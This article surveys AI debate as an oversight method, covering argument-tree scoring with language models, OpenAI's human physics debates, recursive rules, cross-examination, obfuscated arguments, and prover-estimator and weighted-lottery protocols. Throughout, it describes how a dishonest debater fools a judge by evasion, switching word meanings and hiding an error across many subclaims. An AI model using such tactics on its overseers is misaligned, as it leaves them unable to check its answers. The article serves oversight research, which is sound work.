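The burden of proof is less one-sided in AI debate than in Caminada's game, where the opponent only has to raise enough doubt, so a question that nobody can settle counts as a loss for the proponent. *The Skeptic's Argumentation Game*, by Bowers, Xia and Ludäscher, treats such a position as a draw. In most AI debates, both sides defend an answer and the judge must pick one, so doubt about one answer helps only if the other looks better.

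Dispute games also give the players every argument and attack in advance, so the proponent can calculate that E is the right reply to Alaska. AI debaters have to invent their arguments as they go, and an honest debater may know that an objection is wrong without finding the reply that shows it. The last speaker in a dispute game wins because no reply exists, but an AI debater may get the last word only because the debate reached its length limit.

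Finally, Dung's framework takes every attack as valid and has no judge who can make a mistake. If the expedited service takes eight weeks, D should not defeat the passport objection, but the calculation still accepts D. In a debate, the opponent can challenge D, and the judge has to decide who is right. If the judge wrongly rejects D, the passport objection stands again and the judge rejects Bali too. A single mistake at the end of a line of argument can therefore reverse the answer to the original question, and the theorem about winning strategies does not cover such mistakes.

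### Language models that build and score argument trees

Language models can now write the graph themselves. *MArgE* (2025) describes ArgLLMs, a method that Freedman and colleagues published the same year for checking whether a claim is true. A language model generates arguments for and against the claim, and can add arguments for and against those. Each argument has a base score, and a fixed formula combines the scores from the bottom of the tree up to calculate the claim's final strength. If that strength is at least 0.5, the system labels the claim true. *MArgE* extends the approach to several language models working together, and *ArgLLM-App* (2026) provides an interactive system for argumentative reasoning with language models.

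The formula matters because these trees can contain support as well as attacks. One common rule, DF-QuAD, combines supporters with strengths *s*₁ and *s*₂ into 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂), and does the same for attackers. The difference between total support and total attack then moves the claim's score up or down from its base value.

If a claim has a base score of 0.5, one attacker of strength 0.8 and one supporter of strength 0.6, the attack is stronger by 0.2. The claim's score falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4, and the system labels the claim false. If the model then adds a second supporter of strength 0.6 that makes the same point in different words, the formula counts it as new evidence. Total support rises to 0.84, the claim's score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52, and the label changes to true.

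Other systems change how the tree gets its scores. In *ART* (2026), one language model plays both supporter and attacker, and the system compares arguments in pairs before calculating their strengths. To save computation, it limits the tree to two levels, so it may miss mistakes that only a longer exchange would expose. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) uses the strength calculation during training, both to teach a model to assign base scores and to reward the model that writes the arguments. It can also label a claim uncertain.

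Replacing the judge with a formula means that no one has to read the argument tree and makes the calculation easy to check, but the result still depends on arguments and scores from language models. If a model gives a false argument a high score, the formula will pass the error up the tree. These systems also give debaters no reason to look for that error, because neither side is rewarded for winning. In AI debate, the judge's verdict provides that reward.

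## OpenAI's human debates on physics questions, 2019–2020

In the second half of 2019, a group at OpenAI moved from images to written debates. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe running debates between human players, looking at how the dishonest debater got away with a false answer, and changing the rules to prevent it.

The human debaters stood in for AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Rules that make honesty the best strategy for a human expert might also make it the best strategy for an AI system in training. If no such rules exist for human experts, it will probably also be difficult to train AI systems on questions that people can't check.

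Barnes and colleagues report observations from internal trials but no accuracy table or win rates, so their account is better evidence of how debates fail than of how well the new rules worked. In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for what they had done.

### From crowdworkers to a 90 percent target

The first debates had very little structure. Two debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters (about 60 words) at a time. The group planned to show the transcripts to many judges on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and compare their accuracy with two baselines. The easier baseline was judges' accuracy before reading any arguments. The harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation defending either the correct answer or an incorrect one. This harder baseline resembles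 consultancy, but with one written explanation instead of a conversation.

The workers who judged the debates tried to finish as quickly as possible, even when Barnes and colleagues screened for smart ones. The group also suspected that judges and debaters needed to interact more, so it switched to better judges who could do this. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Careless judging could no longer explain the failures, so the group turned to the rules.

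Barnes and colleagues also changed their measure of success. Judges should pick the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time, taking at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The experimenters and players should also feel that dishonest answers are at a fundamental disadvantage. They chose this measure because they wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, and a protocol can beat a baseline by a few points while judges still accept many lies. The high target was also quicker to test, because a few debates are enough to identify a protocol that falls far short of 90 percent.

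Each time a set of rules failed, the group tried to state the problem precisely and design a rule to fix it. If a set of rules ever worked reliably, they planned to test it with harder questions, more debates and perhaps a bounty for breaking it. They mostly used their own players because they kept finding easy failures.

### Why physics problems instead of hidden texts

Barnes and colleagues also tried hidden-passage tasks but settled on problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky questions that require understanding but little calculation. One problem is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing.

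A judge who can't see a text can usually understand a passage once a debater quotes it, but a judge who doesn't know physics can read a correct explanation and still be confused because the concepts are unfamiliar. Barnes and colleagues thought debate would have to cope with this difficulty, so they wanted their trials to include it.

Suitable questions had to confuse smart, attentive judges but not the debaters. The experimenters also had to understand each problem well enough to tell which claims were correct. They avoided questions that a single argument could settle, and questions in formal mathematics, where they were already fairly confident that debate would work.

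Some promising questions were unusable. Videos show that a slinky behaves in a surprising way, but nobody in the group could find a convincing explanation. An honest debater could only have pointed to the videos, but the group wanted to test explanations. Other questions were unusable because the group, while preparing the dishonest side, found a reasonable case for the supposedly wrong answer.

Barnes and colleagues were looking for the easiest questions that debate ought to handle but didn't. Failures on these questions are informative because debate would probably have at least as much trouble with harder ones. Success would have been weaker evidence that debate could handle difficult questions.

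### Evasion, framing and order

In free-text debates, the honest debater had no way to keep the debate on the flaw in the opponent's argument. In one debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question and asked one of their own.

Judges had trouble keeping track of which questions and objections a debater had answered. Many debates never narrowed to a disagreement, and the debaters just repeated their most compelling points in slightly different words.

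Barnes told Filan that the difficulty was more fundamental than reading comprehension. If two physicists each claim that the other has made a mistake, a judge who doesn't understand the problem can't tell which alleged mistake to investigate. The debaters do know, so the rules should let them direct the debate.

A dishonest debater could also win by controlling how the judge thought about the problem. They broke the question down in a misleading way and made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. When they did this persuasively and the honest debater could only attack their case, the debate went worse than when the honest debater built the case.

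Barnes and colleagues also worried about first- and last-mover advantages, such as the one in the 2018 pixel game, though they don't report measuring any. Evan Hubinger, who advised the group, pointed to an imbalance between attack and defence in competitive policy debate. The group decided that both debaters should move simultaneously, make their own positive case, and have a chance to attack the other's.

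### The recursive rules

By the end of 2019, Barnes and colleagues considered the following rules the most promising:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it.
2. Both debaters write their arguments simultaneously. Each supports their position with two to four claims. The position and its supporting claims can take up to 250 characters in total, or about 40 words.
3. Both debaters then write objections simultaneously. Each can raise any number of objections, either to particular claims or to the overall structure of the opponent's argument, within another 250 characters.
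4. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument. By challenging an objection, a debater agrees to let the whole debate depend on it.
5. If there are any challenged objections, the debate recurses on one of them, which the dishonest debater chose in these trials. That objection and the claim it concerns become the subject of a new round, and the depth limit falls by one.
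6. The debate ends when the depth limit is zero or no challenged objections remain. The judge decides whether the claim and objection together are more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. Whoever wins this last round wins the debate.

When a debate reaches its depth limit, the debaters still write arguments and objections in the last round but skip steps 4 and 5. A debate with a depth limit of three therefore has at most four rounds of up to 1,000 characters each, so the judge would read no more than 4,000 characters, or about 650 words. The judge focuses on the last round and uses the earlier ones to understand what its claims mean.

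To save space, debaters could label a piece of text with a number and refer to it by that number. The judge could trust that the number stood for exactly those words. As with a verified quote, the guarantee covered only the wording, though here the words came from the debate itself.

These rules make evasion harder because a debater can no longer ignore an objection, but has to accept it or risk the debate on it. However, Barnes and colleagues introduced simultaneous turns, recursion and strict length limits together and published no comparison between them, so their account isn't enough to tell how much each rule helped.

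### Counting primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The correct answer is eight, but the dishonest debater claims nine.

| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection | Primes in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 primes up to 20 | 8 primes | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 |
| 2 | 5 primes up to 10 | 4 primes | 2, 3, 5, 7 |
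| 3 | 2 primes between 5 and 10 | 1 prime | 7 |

In the first round, the dishonest debater has to break the total of nine into smaller counts. If they claim five primes up to 10, they need four more between 10 and 20. The second count is correct, so the mistake must be in the first. The honest debater objects that there are only four primes up to 10, the dishonest debater challenges this, and the debate recurses on it.

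In the second round, the dishonest debater has to split the five primes it claims there are up to 10. Three of them can be 2, 3 and 5, the primes up to 5, so the other two must lie between 5 and 10. This is true if "between" includes 5, since the range then contains 5 and 7, but false if it excludes 5, since the range then contains only 7.

Before raising an objection, the honest debater asks the dishonest debater to define "between 5 and 10" using <, > and =. The dishonest debater answers that it means greater than 5 and no greater than 10. The two ranges now fit together without overlapping, but the claim that the upper range contains two primes is false. If the dishonest debater had included 5, the honest debater could have objected to the argument's structure because it counted 5 twice.

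The third round covers the range from 6 to 10. Since no challenged objections remain, the judge can check those five numbers, see that only 7 is prime, and rule for the honest debater. That ruling also settles the original question about the primes up to 20 without the judge having to count the others.

### What counts as the iceberg

Barnes and colleagues found ambiguity much harder to deal with in the physics debates than in the prime example, where the honest debater could clear it up with one question. Recursion made the ambiguity more noticeable. When a debate narrows to one claim, the judge loses much of the context that would show how a debater used the same words elsewhere.

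Suppose a dishonest debater wants to establish *Y* and argues that *X* is true and that *X* implies *Y*. *X* is ambiguous, and on one reading it is true but doesn't imply *Y*, while on another it implies *Y* but is false. When the honest debater challenges either step of the argument, the dishonest debater adopts the reading on which that step holds. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold claim but retreats to a weaker one when challenged.

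In one physics debate, the dishonest debater argued that when air trapped in a floating iceberg escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. Suppose the iceberg weighs 90 grams and so displaces 90 cubic centimetres of water. At first, 70 cubic centimetres of ice and 20 of air lie below the waterline. When the air escapes, water fills the hole and the iceberg sinks until 90 cubic centimetres of ice are below the waterline. The ice now displaces 90 cubic centimetres instead of 70, but the total displacement is still 90, so no water spills.

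The statement that the displacement increases is therefore true if "the iceberg" means only the ice. But water would spill over only if the total displacement increased, and it doesn't. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack.

The honest debater could try to explain this switch to the judge, but the explanation used up much of the character limit and was hard to follow. Barnes and colleagues found that explaining the switch didn't work reliably. They also couldn't tell judges to rule against anyone who was ambiguous, because an honest debater with 250 characters will be ambiguous too. They expected the problem to get much worse with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement.

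The same problem affects the 2018 procedure for halving a long computation. A computer's full state at the midpoint may be too long to fit in the transcript, so the debater can only describe it vaguely. After a couple of rounds, the start, midpoint and end of the disputed stretch may all be described vaguely. Many exact midpoint states might be consistent with the start and many others with the end, even if none is consistent with both. The honest debater knows there is a mistake but can't tell which half contains it, because the opponent hasn't committed to an exact midpoint state.

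Barnes told Filan that she had considered making debaters write down every claim they might need in advance, but no list could cover everything an opponent might ask. A conversation with Chelsea Voss inspired a different solution, which the group called cross-examination. The protocol saves a copy of a debater immediately after they write something. Later, the opponent can question that copy outside the main debate, with each question and answer limited to 200 characters. The copy doesn't know what has happened in the debate since it was saved. The opponent can ask the question perhaps ten times and show the judge one answer in place of an argument. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "displacement" includes the air. If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest debater challenges the conclusion that water spills over, and if the copy says it includes the air,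 they challenge the claim that the displacement increases. If the answers are inconsistent or evasive, they show that to the judge. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and consists of problems whose solutions can take exponential time to check, but this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues also found the rule promising in several practical examples.

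### How the judge should read honesty and concessions

Barnes and colleagues told judges that both debaters were trying their best to be convincing, but that only one was trying to be helpful and make true claims. Judges could therefore accept anything both debaters agreed on. If judges found compelling evidence that a debater had lied or been misleading, that debater should lose. Looking for evidence of a lie can be much easier than judging which argument is stronger overall.

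In real training, both AI debaters might lie. Barnes and colleagues argue that this doesn't change the best strategy. If a judge who follows the instructions prefers an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time, honesty is still optimal, however the judge rules between two liars. But honesty could be harder to learn when both debaters lie. A debater that cuts its lies from ten to two might earn no extra reward, so training might never lead it to tell none.

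When a debate ended early because the debaters had conceded every objection, the judge was to assume that each objection would probably have succeeded in a further round, and that there were no obvious, probably valid objections to the remaining claims. Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that this was wrong.

They give the example of a dishonest debater with a 10 percent chance of winning, who gains by raising any objection that has a better than 10 percent chance of succeeding. Suppose this debater raises one with a 15 percent chance. If the honest debater challenges it, the honest debater has an 85 percent chance of winning. If the objection is minor, conceding it might leave the honest debater with an 88 percent chance, so the honest debater should concede. The judge would then assume that the objection was probably valid, even though it had only a 15 percent chance of succeeding.

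Better instructions are hard to write because what the judge can infer from a concession depends on when debaters choose to concede, which in turn depends on what they expect the judge to infer. Barnes and colleagues did not resolve this.

Barnes and colleagues also suspected that cross-examination might make training unstable. A dishonest debater benefits from answers that its opponent can't predict but its own copies give consistently. Since the opponent is a copy of the same model, it may be able to predict whatever the copies agree on. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must choose the same move but can't coordinate in secret. They thought this game had no equilibrium, meaning that under any pair of strategies, at least one team could do better by changing its own.

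### The rules later in 2020

By August 2020, the group had a web interface for debates and was training people to play the honest side. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes invited outsiders who were good at physics, argument and deception to try to beat them. The questions now included some probability puzzles and problems from *Thinking Physics*. The judges were again recruited from Mechanical Turk, but this time they went through a selection process. They judged only the last round and had five minutes to do so. Barnes expected the better answer to win if the honest debater understood why it was good and had practised the honest strategy.

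*Debate update*, published by Barnes and Christiano in December 2020, describes how they selected judges. Workers they had recruited through Positly were often inattentive or weak at critical reasoning, so they accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, to exclude people who might have known the answer without the debate.

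Some debates had turned into disputes about what the original problem meant. The researchers added a "question-definer", a person who knew about as much physics as the judges and answered questions about the wording. This person saw neither the debate nor the answer, so their replies couldn't simply settle the problem.

Cross-examination requires a saved copy of a debater, which is impossible with humans, so the experiments needed a substitute. In one version, if a debater gave an answer that their opponent hadn't expected, the players went back to the disputed statement, agreed on its meaning, and continued from there. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

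An alternative used teams of two. If a debater suspected that an opponent had changed their story, the opponent's teammate would answer the same question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. The accuser's teammate would then try to tell which answer was the teammate's, and a correct guess would win the debate. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this method when they first described it. A reader pointed out that a blind guess would be right half the time, so a team with less than a 50 percent chance of winning would benefit from accusing its opponent. In Barnes and Christiano's version, a debater's teammate simply answers the cross-examination questions, which gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

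Dishonest debaters could still make a series of true claims with a misleading overall implication. For example, they might correctly say that the iceberg sinks and that more of its ice is now under water, leaving the judge to infer that the water level rises. An honest debater who had to dispute one of these claims would have nothing false to attack. So Barnes and Christiano added to every round the question of which answer was better, given everything the debaters had said in that round. The honest debater could recurse on that question and explain why the claims didn't support the conclusion.

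OpenAI's researchers stopped asking whether claims were true or false. Some statements don't fit easily into either category, as with "The King of France is bald" when France has no king. Under the later rules, each debater broke their argument into questions and answers, and the opponent could propose better answers. The judge then only had to compare two answers to the same question.

Uncertain claims required a different way of scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98 percent while the dishonest debater says 99.99 percent. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what turns out to be true, the dishonest debater wins 98 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters on how much probability they gave to the truth, so that overconfidence could lower a debater's score.

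Under a logarithmic score, for example, the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02 points, over the honest one when the claim is true, and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3 points, when it is false. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater can expect to gain about 2 points and lose about 10.6, so the honest debater does better overall despite losing most of the individual comparisons.

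The honest debater also needed a way to express how claims depended on each other. They might know that claims A and B couldn't both be true, but not know which was false. If they gave each a probability of 50 percent, the judge might conclude that there was a 25 percent chance that both were true. Under the later rules, the debaters answered each question assuming that the earlier answers were correct. The honest debater could therefore give A a 50 percent chance, and B no chance if A was true.

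Barnes and Christiano also made debaters give up part of their score to choose where to recurse, so that a dishonest debater couldn't keep returning to the same question. Barnes told Filan that she thought changes to the rules had fixed problems such as ambiguity and debates that focused on the wrong point, but neither she nor Christiano published win rates to support this. None of their changes solved the problem of false arguments so large that neither debater could find the mistake.

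## Who picks the disputed subclaim, and when zooming in misses the error

A debate that zooms in can expose a false answer only if it reaches a false step. If the last round covers a true step, the judge can rule correctly on that step and still get the original question wrong. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who chooses the subclaim and what they know at the time.

In the 2018 scheme, one debater breaks an answer into parts and the opponent picks which part to dispute. This helps an honest opponent who knows where the mistake is, because the dishonest debater has no say in the choice.

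In 2019, Barnes and colleagues had no settled rule for choosing among the challenged objections, so they let the dishonest debater choose. They considered this conservative, since honest debaters who win under an unfavourable rule should also win under a more favourable one. The dishonest debater could avoid debating its own false claims by choosing one of its objections to the honest debater's argument, but it then had to win on a point that the honest debater had agreed could decide the debate.

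Under the rules Barnes and Christiano had adopted by December 2020, both debaters said after each round whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue. If only one was willing, that debater chose the next subclaim. If both were, one was picked at random to choose it. If neither was, the debate ended.

None of these rules helps an honest debater who knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake.

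### Errors that neither debater can find

Barnes met this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that it must squirt equally far from both if there is no friction, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure and seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure, so its water should go further. On the honest side, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not point to a flaw.

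The honest debater could have relied on the perpetual motion argument and hoped the judge found it more convincing. But the judge would then have had to weigh two large arguments against each other, and Barnes and colleagues doubted that this would work in fields the judge didn't understand.

Barnes and Christiano called such cases obfuscated arguments. One of their examples uses a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick a value *X* and claim that the number has no factors below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but reliably telling which would let the honest debater factor the number, and no one knows how to do that efficiently. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. The dishonest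 debater can say the same about the proof that the computer's test works.

A judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, but Barnes and Christiano found that they could write obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They saw no clear way to distinguish these from honest arguments, which can also be long and depend on every step, though they hadn't systematically checked whether other experts could find the errors. An honest debater might object that the whole approach looks suspicious, but this suspicion may come from experience solving many physics problems, which the judge can't check in a debate.

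A dishonest debater can use formal logic to defend any false claim *F*. The debater picks a statement *A* that has an even chance of being true, then claims both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, the second claim is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false and the second counts as true under the rules of logic. Exactly one claim is therefore false, and neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater can split each claim again similarly. Ten rounds of splitting give 1,024 final claims, only one of them false.

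### Why guessing fails

Barnes and colleagues describe a similar problem with counting. Suppose the debaters know the exact total for a list and can count short stretches of it exactly, but can only estimate longer ones. The dishonest debater overstates the total by 8, then estimates the count in each half and spreads the excess between them, so each half is on average 4 too high. The honest debater has only the same estimates, and so has to guess which half to dispute.

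Treat the excess as eight separate errors. Each guess has an even chance of keeping any given error in the debate, so the expected number of errors halves every time:

8 → 4 → 2 → 1 → 1/2 → … → 8/2¹⁰ = 8/1,024.

After ten halvings, the final piece contains 8/1,024 errors on average, or one error in every 128 debates. The chance that it contains any error is at most 1 in 128, so a judge who checks it perfectly will find nothing wrong more than 99 percent of the time. After only three halvings, it would still contain one error on average, because 2³ is 8. The honest debater probably finds nothing once the number of halvings is well above the base-2 logarithm of the number of errors.

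Running enough debates to cover all 1,024 pieces would eliminate the savings that zooming was supposed to bring. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might still verify arguments too large for an unaided person, but perhaps only if those arguments were small compared with the computation used in training.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol, first published in 2025, in which the honest opponent doesn't have to find the error. Doubly-efficient debate (2023) avoided obfuscation by dropping recursion and making debaters write out the whole argument. Prover-estimator debate keeps recursion but changes what each debater does.

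The prover breaks the question into subclaims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate recurses on that subclaim. In each round, the prover's reward is

stake × direction × (result − estimate).

The direction is +1 if the prover says the estimate is too low and −1 if it says the estimate is too high. The result is 1 if the subclaim is found true and 0 if it is found false. Before the last round, the result depends on the estimator's probabilities for the next set of subclaims, so the prover gains by predicting where the estimator will contradict itself. In the last round, the human judge decides the result. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

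Suppose a dishonest prover offers eight subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 7/8 chance of being true while maintaining that they are not all true. If the prover picks one and says the estimate is too low, it gains 1/8 when the subclaim is true and loses 7/8 when it is false. With a stake of 1, its expected reward is

7/8 × 1/8 − 1/8 × 7/8 = 0.

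Saying that the estimate is too high also earns nothing on average. The estimator only has to state its uncertainty accurately, whereas in the original scheme the honest opponent would have had to guess which subclaim was false, with a one-in-eight chance of success.

An honest prover gains little from disputing a single step when a dishonest estimator spreads its error over many steps. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 100 steps that must all hold. The estimator can give each step a 99 percent chance of being true and still insist that the conclusion is false, because one unknown step must be wrong. The prover can show that any single estimate is too low, but gains only 0.01 times the stake.

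Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover to find a *stable* breakdown of the question. A breakdown is ρ-stable if the chance of reaching the wrong conclusion is at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. For a chain of 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100. In their example of a more stable argument, a drug works if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. With 90 studies, 60 support the drug, and 15 of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority. To overturn the conclusion, an estimator must doubt the supporting studies by at least 15/60, or 1/4, on average, so ρ is 4. Doubts this large give the honest prover a substantial error to correct. The stakes also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so catching the estimator late can outweigh earlier losses.

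Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover who has a stable breakdown and can answer every subclaim expects a positive reward against any estimator. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward low without using vastly more computation. The honest estimator can still defeat an unstable argument that is false, but the protocol may also reject one that is true, such as a correct mathematical proof in which every line is essential.

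However, "not vastly more" can still be a lot, because the bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. With eight subclaims, this factor alone is nearly 17 million. The proof also builds the estimator by a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice, and training would have to find a suitable estimator some other way. The main theorem in an earlier preprint had an error caused by its definition of stability. Three of the co-authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and fixed it.

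### Choosing by weighted lottery

In October 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. One debater breaks the claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. The opponent can win immediately by showing that the argument is too sensitive, meaning ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, the opponent draws the next subclaim at random, with weighted probabilities. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge rules on the last subclaim drawn.

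In the drug example, the lottery is equally likely to pick any of the 60 supposedly supporting studies. If the conclusion is false, the debater must have misrepresented at least 15 of them, so the lottery picks a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time. If the debater instead claims a majority of 50 out of 99 studies, a single error would overturn it. The opponent could then object that the argument is too sensitive to errors, without having to check any study.

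For other arguments, the opponent calculates weights that make the total over all subclaims as small as possible, while giving every set of errors that would change the conclusion a total weight of at least 1. The minimum total is ρ. Drawing subclaims in proportion to their weights finds an error with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, and at least (1/ρ)ᵈ in all *d* rounds.

With ρ = 4 and five rounds, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false answer, and about 4,700 repetitions would catch it 99 percent of the time. That is far fewer than the roughly 5.9 billion endpoints in a tree with 90 subclaims at each of five levels. But if an argument is split in half ten times and both halves must be true at every split, ρ is 2 and the guaranteed minimum chance is again 1 in 1,024, the same as picking one of the 1,024 endpoints at random. The lottery therefore saves work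 when an answer rests on overlapping evidence, but not when a single false subclaim would invalidate the whole argument.

This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the prover-estimator guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over many questions. Honest play is also the best strategy whatever the other debater does. The opponent needs to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, but doesn't need to know which of them are false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that any protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers needs on the order of ρᵈ questions, so no such protocol can do substantially better.

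These theorems assume an idealised judge whose answers at the bottom of the tree are correct by definition. Experiments are needed to show whether real people can judge an isolated step.

### Ought's test of judging one step at a time

The research organisation Ought tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An employee read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The employee supported the claim with subclaims and quotes from the review. A second person who had read the review added rebuttals, which also had to be quotes.

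Other participants each saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely the claim in that step was to be true. At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates and accepted the original claim only if every step passed. No debater chose a path through the tree, so the experiment tested the judge's part of a recursive debate but not the choice of subclaim.

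Ought collected 2,722 judgements and compared three versions of each argument. At depth 0, participants saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotes for and against it. At depth 2, they also saw subclaims linking the quotes to the claim.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
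| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These results make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the cutoffs for accepting a step after seeing the data. It chose them separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80 percent of accepted claims true. With the median estimate and a cutoff of 75 percent, accuracy at depth 2 was only 55 percent. The experiment also didn't show that depth 2 was better than depth 1, even though some depth-2 judges saw more text.

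A judge can lose track of an argument when it arrives in pieces. In one of the mistakes, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. Judges missed the gap, and the person writing rebuttals couldn't explain it because they could only quote the review. Under a more lenient rule than the one used for the table's depth-2 row, Ought found nine false claims that judges had accepted. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked missing evidence.

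Short quotes could also leave out important context. A claim that a film was about high-school activists looked plausible because the review called them "kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review suggested that they were older, but this context didn't fit easily into a 200-character rebuttal. True claims were harder to support when a reviewer implied something over several paragraphs without stating it.

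Judging every step also took a lot of work. At depth 2, participants made an average of about 32 judgements per claim to check a statement about a single-page review. A recursive debate would need a ruling on only one step.

### No recursive trial with language models

As of October 2026, no published trial appears to have tested explicit recursion with language-model debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments on their protocol to future work.

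Experiments usually give the judge the whole debate. Khan and colleagues used transcripts of both debaters' arguments, set out round by round. This format is looser than the single line of claims and counterclaims in the 2018 proposal, because the debaters can keep several disputes open and leave the judge to decide which matters. The judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also ruled on the full transcript. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the debaters' instructions described three rounds of argument and then a verdict, with no step for narrowing the dispute.

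*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) comes closer. Its prompts allowed debaters to concede or challenge objections and revise their subclaims, much as OpenAI's rules did. But debaters could also ignore objections, and the judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, assigned a probability to each answer after reading the transcript. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) presents TreeDebater, which uses a tree to record which claims its opponent has attacked and to plan what to say next. The tree is the debater's notes and doesn't determine what the judge rules on.

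Developers have used something like a short recursive debate to train models in mathematics. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* cites a system in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. This nests objections as an argument tree does, but it doesn't test who should choose the disputed subclaim.

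## Human debaters and a hidden story: turns, budgets and certified quotes

A group at New York University has tested debates without recursion, in which people argue in ordinary prose and the judge reads everything they write. In two 2022 experiments, each side made one or two short statements, and neither format helped the judge. In 2023, the group hid the story from the judge and let the debate continue as long as the judge wanted. This time, judges did better with two opposing debaters than with a single expert.

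### Questions that take a whole story to answer

The questions for all three experiments came from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long texts. Most are science fiction stories, and none is longer than about 6,000 words. The question writers had to read the whole text first and write questions that drew on several parts of it.

Two groups of people then answered every question. One group had unlimited time. The other had 40 seconds with the text, enough to skim it or search for a word, and then five seconds to choose an answer. Pang and colleagues put a question in the hard subset, which contains about half of the dataset, if most of the timed group got it wrong. In a separate check, people with unlimited time answered 89.1 percent of the hard questions correctly.

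The speed test makes the hard questions useful for debate, because debaters have little to contribute if the judge can find the answer with a keyword search.

### One argument for each side

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for answers to these questions. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. The writers had 500 characters for each argument and attached one to three extracts from the story, each up to 250 characters. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. The arguments for the two answers were independent, so neither responded to the other.

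The judges were 194 workers from Mechanical Turk, who could see the full story for only 90 seconds. In one condition they had only the story, in another they also had the extracts, and in a third they had the story, the extracts and the arguments. Clicking on an extract took them to that part of the story. No one judged the same question twice.

Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately for three groups of questions, depending on which readers had found the wrong answer tempting when they tested the dataset:

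| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and extracts | Story, extracts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and unhurried readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The extracts improved accuracy in every group. Adding the arguments lowered it slightly each time, but Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect.

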